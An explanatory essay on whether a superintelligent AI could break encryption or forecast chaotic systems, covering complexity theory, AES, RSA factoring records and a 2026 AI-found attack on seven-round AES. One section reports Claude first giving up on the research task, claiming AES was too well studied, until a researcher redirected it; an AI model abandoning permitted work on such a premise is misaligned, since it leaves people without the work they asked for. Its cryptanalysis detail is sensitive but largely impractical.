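# Could a superintelligence break modern cryptography or predict chaotic systems far ahead?

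## What it means to break a cipher or to forecast a chaotic system

Encryption turns a readable message into one that only the holder of the right key can read. Banks, messaging apps and governments depend on it. A chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, follows fixed rules, but small differences in its starting state soon lead to quite different outcomes. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work but still bound by physics and mathematics. Whether it could read encrypted messages without the key, or forecast a chaotic system far beyond the present range, depends on what makes each task hard.

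In *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, Marin Ivezic, founder of the consulting firm Applied Quantum, points out that an AI program is a series of operations on ordinary chips, so it faces the same computational limits as any other program. In his view, no advance in machine learning can overcome the hardness of the problems on which encryption rests. He calls it a category error to imagine a superintelligent program spotting a hidden pattern in RSA or AES, two of the most widely used ciphers.

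AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, a guest commentary from September 2026, argues the opposite. AI models had just settled several mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and the security of much encryption is itself an open mathematical problem. Attacks on ciphers also suit the way developers train these models. An attack either recovers the key or fails, which gives a clear signal for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and developers can make exercises of increasing difficulty by weakening a cipher to different degrees. AI systems could also put in many more hours than human cryptographers. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, from which the commentary infers a few thousand active researchers, with perhaps a few hundred working on any one family of newer schemes.

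The two pieces disagree less than their titles suggest. Ivezic concedes that the strength of these schemes is "a conjecture" and that a mathematical breakthrough could overturn it, and the commentary predicts that a large part of cryptography will survive. They disagree about how likely an AI is to find the breakthrough. Ivezic relied on the fact that AI had produced no new algorithms of this kind when he wrote. That part of his argument is now out of date, because in July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in 60 hours of work. But Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, reported at the end of November that no AI had publicly broken any widely used encryption algorithm.

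### Three kinds of limit

A task can be impossible because the information it requires is missing. If someone tosses a coin, hides it and melts it down, no amount of thought will recover how it landed. Similarly, a forecaster who has measured the wind to one decimal place cannot deduce the second, though intelligence may help in deciding what to measure next.

In other cases the information is available, but extracting it takes too much computation. An intercepted message and a little knowledge of its contents are usually enough to determine the key. A computer could try every possible key until one produced sensible text, but there are too many keys for this to be practical. Using more or faster machines shortens the search only in proportion to their number and speed.

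An efficient method may also exist that nobody has found. This lack of knowledge is the one limit that greater intelligence could clearly overcome. SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to withstand even quantum computers, passed the early rounds of an official evaluation in the United States. In 2022 researchers published an attack that, according to AI Frontiers, took about an hour on a standard PC. The attack required a new idea, but no new hardware or information.

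People estimate how much computation an attack needs from the best method they know, so they can't tell whether a cipher is infeasible to break or has a shortcut nobody has found. SIKE seemed to require too much computation to break until researchers found a much faster attack in 2022. Only a proof that no faster method exists could rule out such a shortcut, and nobody has one for the ciphers in daily use.

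### Keys, bits of security and breaks

In secret-key encryption, the sender and receiver use the same key to lock and unlock the message. Almost all ciphers from the Caesar cipher of ancient Rome until the 1970s worked this way, and AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001, still does. The practical weakness is that the two parties must first share the key in secret.

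Public-key encryption lets people communicate secretly without sharing a key beforehand. The receiver publishes one key and keeps a related one private, and anyone can use the published key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977, was the first practical scheme of this kind to be published. When a browser connects to a website, it uses the site's public key to agree on a new shared secret, and a secret-key cipher then protects the rest of the session. An eavesdropper who could break the opening exchange would obtain the shared secret and could read the rest of the session.

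The security of public-key encryption is less certain than that of secret-key ciphers. A designer of secret-key ciphers can scramble data in many ways, and can add more scrambling if in doubt. Public-key encryption needs a mathematical structure orderly enough to let strangers agree on a secret, and mathematicians have found only a few that work. AI Frontiers therefore focuses its warning on public-key encryption, and raises the possibility that no such structure is safe.

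Cryptographers measure the strength of a scheme in bits. A scheme has *k* bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2^*k* operations, so each added bit doubles the attacker's work. AES with a 128-bit key has about 128 bits of security because no known attack is much faster than trying the keys one by one. That search takes 2^127 attempts on average, or about 1.7 × 10^38, which Ivezic calculates would take some 5 × 10^21 years at a billion attempts per second. Known attacks on RSA are much faster than trying every key, so a 2048-bit RSA key offers only about 112 bits of security, and matching the 128 bits of AES takes a 3072-bit key.

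Cryptographers call a scheme "broken" when someone finds an attack that needs clearly fewer operations than the scheme's designers claimed, even if nobody could ever carry it out. An attack is practical only if somebody has the resources to run it. Ivezic imagines a discovery that reduced the number of operations needed to attack AES from 2^128 to 2^100. That would be an enormous result, but the attack would still take about 10^30 operations, and a million machines, each doing a billion per second, would need some 40 million years to finish.

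Where a result falls between these two senses depends on how many operations the attack still requires. Anthropic described the HAWK attack as cutting the scheme's key strength in half. Halving the bits reduces the number of operations needed to its square root. A scheme that began with 128 bits would be left with 64, and a thousand machines, each performing a billion operations per second, could complete 2^64 operations in about seven months. The attack exposed no deployed system because HAWK was still a candidate under evaluation, but ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* reports that NIST dropped it from consideration.

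That article is mainly about a weaker result. Anthropic announced in late 2026 that Claude had found an asymptotically faster attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards that are to replace RSA. An asymptotic result describes how the computation required grows as the inputs grow without limit. The new attack is faster than the old ones only for keys much larger than any in use, and it is dramatically slower for real keys. The result lowers confidence in the underlying mathematics but doesn't give anyone a way to read a message.

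### P, NP and the assumption beneath every practical cipher

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, precisely distinguishes checking an answer from finding one. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* defines the classes P and NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that its running time, even on the worst input, grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose yes answers have short certificates that a computer can check efficiently. A completed Sudoku grid is such a certificate, because it can be checked in seconds even though filling it in may take a long time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody has proved whether the two classes are the same.

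Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence at 96 percent in November 2026 (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Two recent results from AI companies had changed his estimate, the first lowering it from 97 percent to 95 and the second raising it to 96.

The P versus NP question matters for encryption because the right key is a certificate, meaning that anyone who holds it can quickly confirm that it opens the message. If P equalled NP, an efficient method of finding keys would also exist. Nicky Mouha, a former NIST cryptographer, told Basu and Sabin that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice. One reason is that a method can run in polynomial time and still be too slow to use. If its running time grew as the fiftieth power of the key length, it would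 take 2^350 steps for a 128-bit key, far more than trying all 2^128 keys. A proof that P equals NP might also establish that a fast method exists without showing what it is.

A proof that P and NP differ would not show that any particular cipher is safe. It would establish only worst-case hardness, meaning that for some problems in NP, every algorithm must be slow on at least some inputs. Other inputs may be manageable. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for a round trip within a given distance, is NP-complete, so an efficient method for all its instances would yield one for every problem in NP. Even so, in March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden, and by May 2004 researchers had proved that no shorter one exists. The proof took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, far less than comparing all possible tours would take.

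A cipher needs average-case hardness, which is a stronger requirement than worst-case hardness. Its users draw their keys at random, so the attacker's problem must be infeasible for practically every key. For schemes based on a problem called learning with errors, the two kinds of hardness are partly linked. Oded Regev showed that random instances of this problem are as hard as the worst instances of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The hardness of those lattice problems is still an assumption.

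A cipher depends on one specific problem, which could turn out to be easy even if other problems in NP are hard. Nobody has shown that factoring, the problem behind RSA, is among the hardest in NP, so a fast way to factor would break RSA without settling whether P = NP. Ivezic therefore overstates his case when he writes that cracking RSA or AES implies a breakthrough on the order of proving P = NP.

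Cryptographers want a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes seems to be one, since recovering the primes from the product is much harder. But nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which nobody has managed to prove either. The security of every practical cipher is therefore an unproved assumption, and the main evidence for it is that able people have tried for decades to find an attack and failed. Their failure is good evidence of what human researchers can do in a few decades, but it is harder to judge from it what a far better mathematician could do.

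### Chaos and the prediction horizon

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that nothing would be uncertain to an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant. Heninger and Johnson (2023) reply in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that exact knowledge of the present might well determine the exact future, but that approximate knowledge of a chaotic system is not enough to predict even its approximate future for long. Knowledge of the present is always approximate because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, outside forces intrude, and heat and quantum effects add uncertainty at the smallest scales.

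The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, measures how fast this matters. It is the average exponential rate at which small errors grow. If δ is the error in the starting state, then after a time *t* the error is roughly

δ × e^(λ*t*).

Suppose the forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Call the time at which this happens *T*. Then

δ × e^(λ*T*) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives λ*T* = ln(Δ/δ), and hence

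*T* = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is the time in which errors grow by a factor of about 2.7. If Δ equals the typical difference between two random states of the system, *T* is the prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess from the system's long-run statistics.

If a system has λ = 1 per day and the starting error is a million times smaller than the tolerated error, the forecast horizon is ln(10^6), or 13.8 days. Making the measurements a thousand times more precise raises the ratio of tolerated to starting error to 10^9 and extends the horizon to 20.7 days, a gain of only 6.9 days.

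| Tolerated error ÷ starting error | Horizon when λ = 1 per day |
|---|---|
| 10^3 | 6.9 days |
| 10^6 | 13.8 days |
| 10^9 | 20.7 days |
| 10^12 | 27.6 days |

Forecasting 100 days ahead would require a ratio of about 3 × 10^43. The formula is idealised, since λ is an average and some starting states are more predictable than others. It also assumes errors grow at the same rate whatever their size, until they become as large as the system allows.

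A superintelligence might reduce the effective error δ by designing better instruments, combining their readings more cleverly or correcting the model's equations. But the horizon grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks, and none of these improvements changes λ, which is a property of the system. Quantum uncertainty also sets a minimum for δ, and therefore a maximum for the horizon. Heninger and Johnson allow that a superintelligence could be better than people at predicting the statistics of chaotic motion, such as how often a certain state will recur, even where it can't predict the sequence of events.

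Exponential growth therefore helps the designer of a cipher and hinders the forecaster. Adding ten bits of security to a secret-key cipher requires little extra computation from the user but multiplies the attacker's work by about a thousand, whereas each thousandfold improvement in a forecaster's measurements extends the forecast by the same fixed number of days. The barrier to forecasting is more secure, because the growth of errors comes from the chaotic motion itself, and no method of calculation can restore digits that nobody measured. The attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key only as long as nobody finds a way to avoid searching through the keys.

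## Secret-key encryption: the one-time pad and AES

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is a secret-key cipher that is safe against any amount of intelligence or computing power. The sender and receiver share a key, which is a list of random letters as long as the message. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds each key letter to the message letter in the same position, starting again at A after Z. The receiver subtracts the key letters to recover the message.

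Suppose the message is STAY and the key is HWNQ. S (18) plus H (7) makes 25, which is Z, and the other letters come out as P, N and O. An eavesdropper who intercepts ZPNO can try all 26^4 = 456,976 keys. One key produces STAY, and the others produce every other four-letter combination.

| Key tried on ZPNO | Message it produces |
|---|---|
| HWNQ | STAY |
| UEJK | FLEE |
| DPFV | WAIT |

Nothing in the ciphertext favours one row over another. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published the general argument in 1949. Let *m* be any four-letter message and *c* the intercepted ciphertext. Exactly one key turns *m* into *c*, and all keys are equally likely, so the probability of seeing *c* is 1/26^4 whatever the message was. Bayes' rule then gives

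P(*m* | *c*) = P(*c* | *m*) × P(*m*) / P(*c*) = P(*m*),

because P(*c* | *m*) and P(*c*) are both 1/26^4. Each message is exactly as probable after the interception as before it. A superintelligence that knew the sender well might guess STAY from the circumstances, but the ciphertext would not improve its guess. It would learn only the length of the message.

The proof depends on three conditions. First, the key must be random. If a program stretches a short password into a long pad, the eavesdropper can try passwords instead, and very few of them will produce sensible text. Second, the key must be as long as the message, since Shannon showed that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. With fewer keys, some messages could not have produced the ciphertext, so the eavesdropper could rule them out. Third, the key must never be reused. Subtracting one ciphertext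 from another that used the same key cancels the key and leaves the difference between the two messages. The eavesdropper can then guess a word in one message and check whether it yields sensible text in the other. American codebreakers read Soviet telegrams in the 1940s because the Soviets had issued some pad pages twice.

These conditions make the pad impractical for most purposes. Two people who want to exchange a gigabyte in secret must first exchange a gigabyte of key by some other secure route. AES can encrypt far more data than that with a 128-bit key. But once the message is longer than a few dozen letters of English, only one key is likely to decrypt it into readable text, and an attacker with enough computing power could find that key.

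### AES and the cost of trying every key

AES encrypts 128 bits at a time, arranged as a grid of four by four bytes. It combines the grid with key material and then applies a series of almost identical rounds. Nasr and Carlini, in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, describe the four steps of a round:

1. A fixed table of 256 entries, the S-box, replaces each byte with another.
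2. The rows of the grid rotate by different numbers of places.
3. A linear formula mixes the four bytes of each column. The last round omits this step.
4. The cipher adds a round key, which it derives from the main key, to the grid bit by bit without carrying (an operation called XOR).

The S-box is the only non-linear step. Without it, every bit of the ciphertext would be a sum of message bits and key bits, and an attacker could break the cipher by solving linear equations. The rotation and mixing spread each change so that after two rounds every byte depends on every byte of the input. AES uses 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, 12 with a 192-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key.

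An attacker with no better method must try the keys one at a time, which takes energy as well as time. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this comes to 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. A search that erased a single bit for each 128-bit key would therefore need at least

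2^128 × 2.87 × 10^−21 ≈ 10^18 joules,

or some 31 gigawatt-years, which is what 31 large power stations produce in a year. A rich country could afford that, so Landauer's limit alone does not protect AES-128. For 256-bit keys the minimum is about 3 × 10^56 joules, as much as one would get by converting the entire mass of nearly two billion suns into energy.

A real search would take far more energy. One AES-128 encryption includes 160 S-box look-ups, each producing eight new bits. A machine that overwrote those bits for every key would erase 1,280 bits per trial rather than one. Today's transistors also release far more heat per switch than Landauer's minimum. If a specialised chip could test a key using a ten-billionth of a joule, searching all 2^128 keys would take about a trillion gigawatt-years.

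Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and computing does not strictly require erasure. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation in reversible steps, so it could undo its work on one key before starting on the next. Such a machine could search the keys using less energy than the minimum calculated above, although practical designs save energy only by running slowly. It would still have just as many keys to test. A billion machines, each testing a billion billion keys per second, would need about 11,000 years to test every 128-bit key and about 4 × 10^42 years to test every 256-bit key.

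### Quantum search

A quantum computer could find the key in fewer steps. In the method Lov Grover published in 1996, the computer holds all *N* possible keys at once. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will return that key. Every amplitude starts at 1/√*N*. Each step runs the cipher on all the keys at once, marks the one that fits a known message, and raises its amplitude by about 2/√*N*. After about (π/4)√*N* steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and a measurement almost certainly returns the right key. In an ordinary search, each key tried adds only 1/*N* to the probability of having found the right one.

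For AES-128, Grover's algorithm reduces the search from 2^128 trials to about 1.4 × 10^19 steps, a little under 2^64. The steps must run in sequence because each acts on the quantum amplitudes left by the previous one. At a million steps per second, a single machine would need about 460,000 years.

Adding machines speeds up a quantum search less than an ordinary one. If *M* machines each take an equal share of the keys, each still needs about √(*N*/*M*) steps, so the search becomes only √*M* times faster. A trillion quantum computers would finish about a million times sooner than one, in roughly five months. Together they would perform a million times as many steps. AES-256 would still require about 2^128 steps in sequence on one machine.

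Bennett and three colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can do substantially better than Grover's if it treats the cipher as a black box, feeding in keys and looking only at what comes out. This limit applies to a superintelligence too, so to do substantially better it would have to exploit the way the cipher works inside.

### The attack on seven rounds

People have found almost nothing of this kind for the full cipher. The best published attack that works with a single unknown key dates from 2011 and uses structures called bicliques. Nasr and Carlini put its advantage over trying every key at about two bits, so an attacker still needs around 2^126 operations to break AES-128.

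Cryptanalysts therefore study versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Attacks become much harder as rounds are added. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 191 code-breaking tasks for AI models, lists the best known attacks on five, six and seven rounds of AES at roughly 2^16, 2^40 and 2^100 operations. A laptop can do 2^16 operations in an instant, while 2^100 is out of reach. In July 2026 Anthropic published a faster attack that Claude Mythos Preview had devised against seven-round AES-128.

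The attack builds on a method called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker obtains encryptions of 256 messages chosen so that, after the first round, they differ in only one byte. Four rounds later, any one byte of the grid gives a sequence of 256 values, one per message. There are 2^2048 possible sequences of this length, but Hüseyin Demirci and Ali Aydın Selçuk showed in 2008 that four rounds of AES can produce at most 2^200 of them. The attacker lists these in a table beforehand, then guesses the few bytes of key that affect the outer rounds, uses the guess to undo those rounds, and looks up the resulting sequence. If it isn't in the table, the guess was wrong.

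A table of 2^200 entries is no use against a cipher with 2^128 keys, so later researchers worked on shrinking it. Orr Dunkelman, Nathan Keller and Adi Shamir replaced each sequence with a tally of how often each value occurs. Changing one of the unknown key bytes only reorders the sequence, so the tally stays the same and the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. In 2013, Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean reduced the attack to 2^99 operations in *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES*.

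Their method still had to try all 256 values of a key byte on the other side of the four-round core. That byte does more than reorder the sequence, because it acts through the S-box. But the S-box is not an arbitrary table. It takes the reciprocal of each byte, in a number system with 256 elements, and then applies a fixed linear map and adds a constant. Claude used this to relate the quantities in the table, written *d*, to the corresponding quantities that the attacker computes from the ciphertexts, written *g*:

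*g* = *s*² × (1/*d*) + *s*.

Here *s* is an unknown byte that stays the same for the whole sequence, and the addition is XOR. Functions of this form are Möbius transformations, and Claude named the idea the Möbius Bridge.

The equation means that the attacker's list is the table's list of reciprocals, multiplied by one unknown number and shifted by another. The attacker needs a fingerprint of the list that stays the same under any such change. With ordinary numbers, for example, multiplying 1, 2 and 4 by 3 and then adding 5 gives 8, 11 and 17. The gaps grow from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, but the second gap is still twice the first. Claude built a fingerprint from ratios of this kind, combined so that the order of the list doesn't matter. It later built one that takes less computation, by shifting and rescaling every list to a standard form. The attacker can compare fingerprints without trying the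 256 values.

Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way takes about 2^19 table look-ups, which would cancel the saving. Claude found shortcuts that reduce this to between about 400 and 1,700, depending on how many of the shortcuts one counts. Nasr and Carlini estimate that the whole attack takes between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 operations, which makes it 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack.

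The attack remains wholly impractical because the attacker must still get the owner of the key to encrypt about 2^105 chosen blocks of text. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026), a plain-language explanation of the result, calculates that transmitting them at a terabyte per second would take about 20 trillion years. The older attack already needed more chosen blocks than operations, so reducing the operations did not lower its largest requirement. Nasr and Carlini also give a version that balances data, time and memory, which lowers the largest requirement from 2^99 to 2^96.3, an improvement of only six or seven times.

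### How Claude found it and how people checked it

According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a researcher built software that let Claude propose ideas and test them by experiment. In the first runs, Claude gave up, reporting that AES was too well studied for any easy findings to remain. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and so don't try, then chose seven rounds of AES as the target. Over the next three days, the researcher sent three substantive messages, none containing any mathematics, which told Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to find something worth publishing.

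*Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tendency in other models, which abandon a line of attack as soon as they read that somebody has declared it blocked. In this case, a person chose the target and kept the model working on it, and the model came up with the idea. A more capable system might not need that encouragement. The published transcript of the discovery is weaker evidence of how the idea arose than a raw log would be, because Anthropic (2026) had Claude rewrite it for clarity.

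The search took about a week and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices for using the model. Two researchers, neither a cryptography specialist, then took nearly a month to convince themselves that the attack was correct.

Nobody can run 2^89 operations, so the researchers tested the attack in two reduced forms. They ran the full attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. On real seven-round AES-128 they recovered 50 keys out of 50, but took two shortcuts. They built only the table entry that should match, instead of all 2^88, and they used their knowledge of the key to find the rare pair of messages the attack depends on. A real attacker would need the 2^105 encryptions to find that pair.

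In a separate test of whether wrong guesses fail, Nasr and Carlini tried all 2^32 values of four key bytes, and only the correct one matched the stored fingerprint. They also have a machine-checked proof that full-length fingerprints of random data almost never match. But the attack uses shortened fingerprints and assumes that wrong guesses behave like random data. The experiments support this assumption, and earlier attacks of the same family also rely on it, but nobody has proved it.

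The total running time is an extrapolation, the number of steps multiplied by the time one step takes. When Nasr and Carlini timed the steps on a processor, the new attack was about 360 times faster than the 2013 attack as published. When they gave the older attack the same programming shortcuts, the new one was about 115 times faster, which is the fairer measure of the mathematical idea.

In Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the result a "modest constant-factor improvement" and much less interesting than the attack on the signature scheme HAWK that Anthropic published the same day. He also doubts how real the speed-up is, since an analysis on paper may not hold up once every detail is worked out. The timings resolve only part of that doubt, because they cover the individual steps but not the time needed to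 look things up in a table far too large for any memory ever built.

Green expects secret-key ciphers to hold up better than public-key ones, and Bruce Schneier has drawn the same contrast. Green thinks many more hours of ordinary analysis probably won't change that. He said that AI systems might succeed with entirely new techniques but had not yet shown the intuition this would take. He adds that they could probably also help designers strengthen the ciphers.

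Human researchers were close to the same idea. One day after Anthropic's announcement, Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026) submitted *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES* to the main archive of cryptography papers. They also use the reciprocal inside the S-box to speed up the 2013 attack, and they remark that its usefulness for such attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined". One day is very little time to write such a paper, so they had probably been working on it already. If so, the Möbius Bridge shows that Claude could match specialists on AES in the summer of 2026, but it is poor evidence that Claude could find ideas they could not.

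The gains were larger on ciphers that fewer people have studied. The best previous attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports, as a preliminary result, that Claude found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. Fluri and colleagues report that two Claude models independently recovered the full 128-bit key of SpoC, an encryption scheme that had competed to become a US standard for small devices, with no rounds removed. So an encryption scheme isn't safe just because it uses a secret key. The case for AES rests on 25 years of failed attacks, and the small gain from Claude's week of work is consistent with that record.

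AI systems have also attacked hash functions built from rounds of AES. A hash function condenses data into a short fingerprint, and a collision is a pair of different inputs with the same fingerprint. Liu and colleagues had AI agents look for collisions, and for one function based on seven rounds of AES-128, their method finds a collision in about nine seconds on a laptop. Finding a collision is much easier than recovering a key, because a hash function contains no secret and the attacker can see and choose everything that goes into it.

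### Whether ciphers leave anything to learn

In *Why Can't We Break Cryptography?* (Computational Complexity, April 2025), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks why computers have mastered Go, translation and protein folding but have not broken encryption. He answers that machine learning works by compression. A network that learns to play Go discards what is random in its examples and keeps a compact, approximate description of good play. A cipher's output is meant to look completely random, so discarding the randomness leaves nothing to learn. Fortnow calls this only the beginnings of a theory.

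A learning method can improve at Go by degrees, because a program that plays nearly the best move is a strong player and small improvements show up in its results. A nearly right key is worthless, so a method that improved its guesses gradually would get no sign that it was close. In tests of the seven-round attack, Nasr and Carlini tried 2^32 guesses, of which 1,020 were wrong in just one byte out of four. None of these 1,020 matched the true fingerprint in more than one of its twelve bytes.

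Researchers have studied the link between learning and cryptography since the 1980s, and part of Fortnow's idea can be made precise. If no efficient method can tell a cipher's output from random bits, no efficient learner can predict that output, because anyone who could predict it could tell the two apart. This argument assumes that the cipher is secure, so it doesn't explain why it is.

Claude's attack does not refute this version of the argument, because Claude worked from the published design of AES rather than learning from ciphertexts. That design is far from random. The whole cipher fits into a short description, and a formula generates its S-box. Fortnow went further and concluded that modern ciphers give an algorithm "no hook" for attacking them. But the reciprocal in the S-box was a hook, and the designers had published it in 1998.

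Nasr and Carlini explain that the trick works for one key byte because only a single S-box separates that byte from the point where the two halves of the attack meet. Every other unknown byte first passes through the column-mixing step, which blends four bytes together and destroys the simple relation. The trick therefore can't remove a second byte, let alone get past three more rounds.

Ordinary machine learning can also detect patterns in the output of weakened ciphers. In 2019 Aron Gohr trained a neural network to distinguish random data from the output of a version of Speck, a small cipher, with fewer rounds than the full one. Each round removes more of the structure that such a network could detect, and designers use enough rounds to leave none that they know how to find. AES-128 has three more rounds than the best attack that exploits such structure can handle. Nobody has proved that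 three extra rounds are enough, but a user who wants a larger margin can switch to AES-256, which has four more rounds than AES-128 and a longer key.

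## RSA on ordinary computers

Unlike AES, RSA depends on a problem, factoring, that people can solve far faster than by exhaustive search.

### A key made from 17 and 97

To create an RSA key, the receiver picks two primes, say 17 and 97, and multiplies them to get the modulus, 1649. The receiver also picks a public exponent, here 5, and publishes it with the modulus. To send the number 10, the sender raises it to the fifth power, which gives 100,000, and divides by 1649. The remainder, 1060, is the ciphertext.

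To decrypt it, the receiver needs a private exponent *d* such that 5 × *d* leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (17 − 1) × (97 − 1) = 1536. The number 1229 works, because 5 × 1229 = 6145 = 4 × 1536 + 1. Raising 1060 to the power 1229 and taking the remainder after dividing by 1649 gives 10 again. Anyone who knows the two primes can calculate 1536 and then easily find *d*, so whoever factors the modulus can read every message encrypted with the public key.

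Nobody has proved the converse, that reading the messages is as hard as factoring. Some badly chosen keys are easier to break. In 1990, Michael Wiener showed how to recover *d* quickly if it is smaller than the fourth root of the modulus (Hittmeir 2026, *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA*). Standard software avoids such keys.

### The number field sieve

The fastest factoring methods look for two squares that leave the same remainder on division by the modulus. For 1649, an attacker can start with the squares just above it:

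- 41² = 1649 + 32, and 32 = 2^5
- 42² = 1649 + 115, and 115 = 5 × 23
- 43² = 1649 + 200, and 200 = 2³ × 5²

Neither 32 nor 200 is a square, but their product is 6400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1649. Since 41 × 43 = 1763 leaves a remainder of 114, we can replace it with 114. The difference 114² − 80² = (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194 is therefore a multiple of 1649. Euclid's algorithm then gives 17 as a common factor of 34 and 1649.

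The numbers 32 and 200 are useful because they are smooth, which means all their prime factors are small. For a large modulus, the attacker collects a huge number of these relations and notes which small primes occur an odd number of times in each. The attacker then solves a large system of linear equations to find a set of relations whose product is a square. Such a set must exist once there are more relations than small primes.

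Large numbers are less likely to be smooth than small ones, so a method that tests smaller numbers needs fewer attempts. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea of John Pollard's in 1988, writes each relation in two number systems at once, the ordinary integers and an extension of them. Both sides must be smooth, but for a large modulus both are much smaller than the numbers in the simpler method. The running time for a modulus *N* is roughly

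exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)),

with a correction to the constant 1.92 that shrinks as *N* grows. The formula assumes that the tested numbers are smooth about as often as random numbers of the same size. Experiments support this, but nobody has proved it.

This running time is sub-exponential. It grows faster than any fixed power of the key's length but more slowly than an exponential. The standard estimates for the sieve, as Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives them, are far below the cost of trying divisors one by one:

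| RSA key length | Trying divisors | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | 2^512 | 2^80 |
| 2048 bits | 2^1024 | 2^112 |
| 3072 bits | 2^1536 | 2^128 |
| 4096 bits | 2^2048 | 2^144 |

Doubling the length of an RSA key from 2048 to 4096 bits multiplies the attacker's work by only 2^32, whereas doubling the length of an AES key squares it. NIST estimates that an RSA key needs 15,360 bits to match the security of AES-256. Decrypting with a key that long takes about 400 times as much computation as with a 2048-bit key.

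### Factoring records and the distance to 2048 bits

In 1991 RSA Security published a list of numbers as a factoring challenge. In 2020 a French and American team factored one of them, RSA-250, which has 250 digits (829 bits). The computation took about 2,700 core-years, equivalent to one processor core running for 2,700 years (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

The record then stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260, an 862-bit number. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used the number field sieve on graphics chips (GPUs) and collected 8.3 billion distinct relations, which he reduced to a system of about 656 million equations. The work took 4,900 GPU-days, worth about $414,000, and more than three quarters of that went on collecting relations.

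Later that month Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896. He used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips (GPUs), according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026), and the work took about ten days, according to The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*. He therefore used at most about 56 GPU-years of computing time.

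The formula for the sieve gives a rough estimate of the work needed to factor a 2048-bit key. Without the correction, it puts RSA-260 at 2.6 times the work of RSA-250, close to the factor of three that Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the RSA-250 team, gave in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. It puts a 2048-bit key at about 35 billion times the work of RSA-896, or about two trillion GPU-years. A hundred million of the same GPUs would need around 20,000 years, even if the huge system of equations fitted into their memory.

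Lu estimates that he cut the computation needed to collect relations to about a tenth of what the best publicly known software required. Factoring a 2048-bit key with the computation that RSA-896 takes would require more than ten further reductions of that size, each applied to the whole computation. A superintelligence would need a different algorithm to get there, because it would run out of inefficiencies to remove from the code long before then.

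### Why no proof protects RSA

Factoring is probably not one of the hardest problems in NP, because both answers to its yes-or-no version have short certificates, meaning proofs that a computer can check quickly. In that version, the question is whether *N* has a prime factor smaller than some bound. If it does, that factor is the certificate. If it doesn't, the certificate is the full list of *N*'s prime factors, which a computer can check are all prime, multiply to *N* and are no smaller than the bound.

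NP-complete problems don't seem to have short certificates for their "no" answers. For example, when a map has no round trip through every city shorter than a given length, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would always prove it. If factoring were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have short certificates for its "no" answers, which most complexity theorists doubt.

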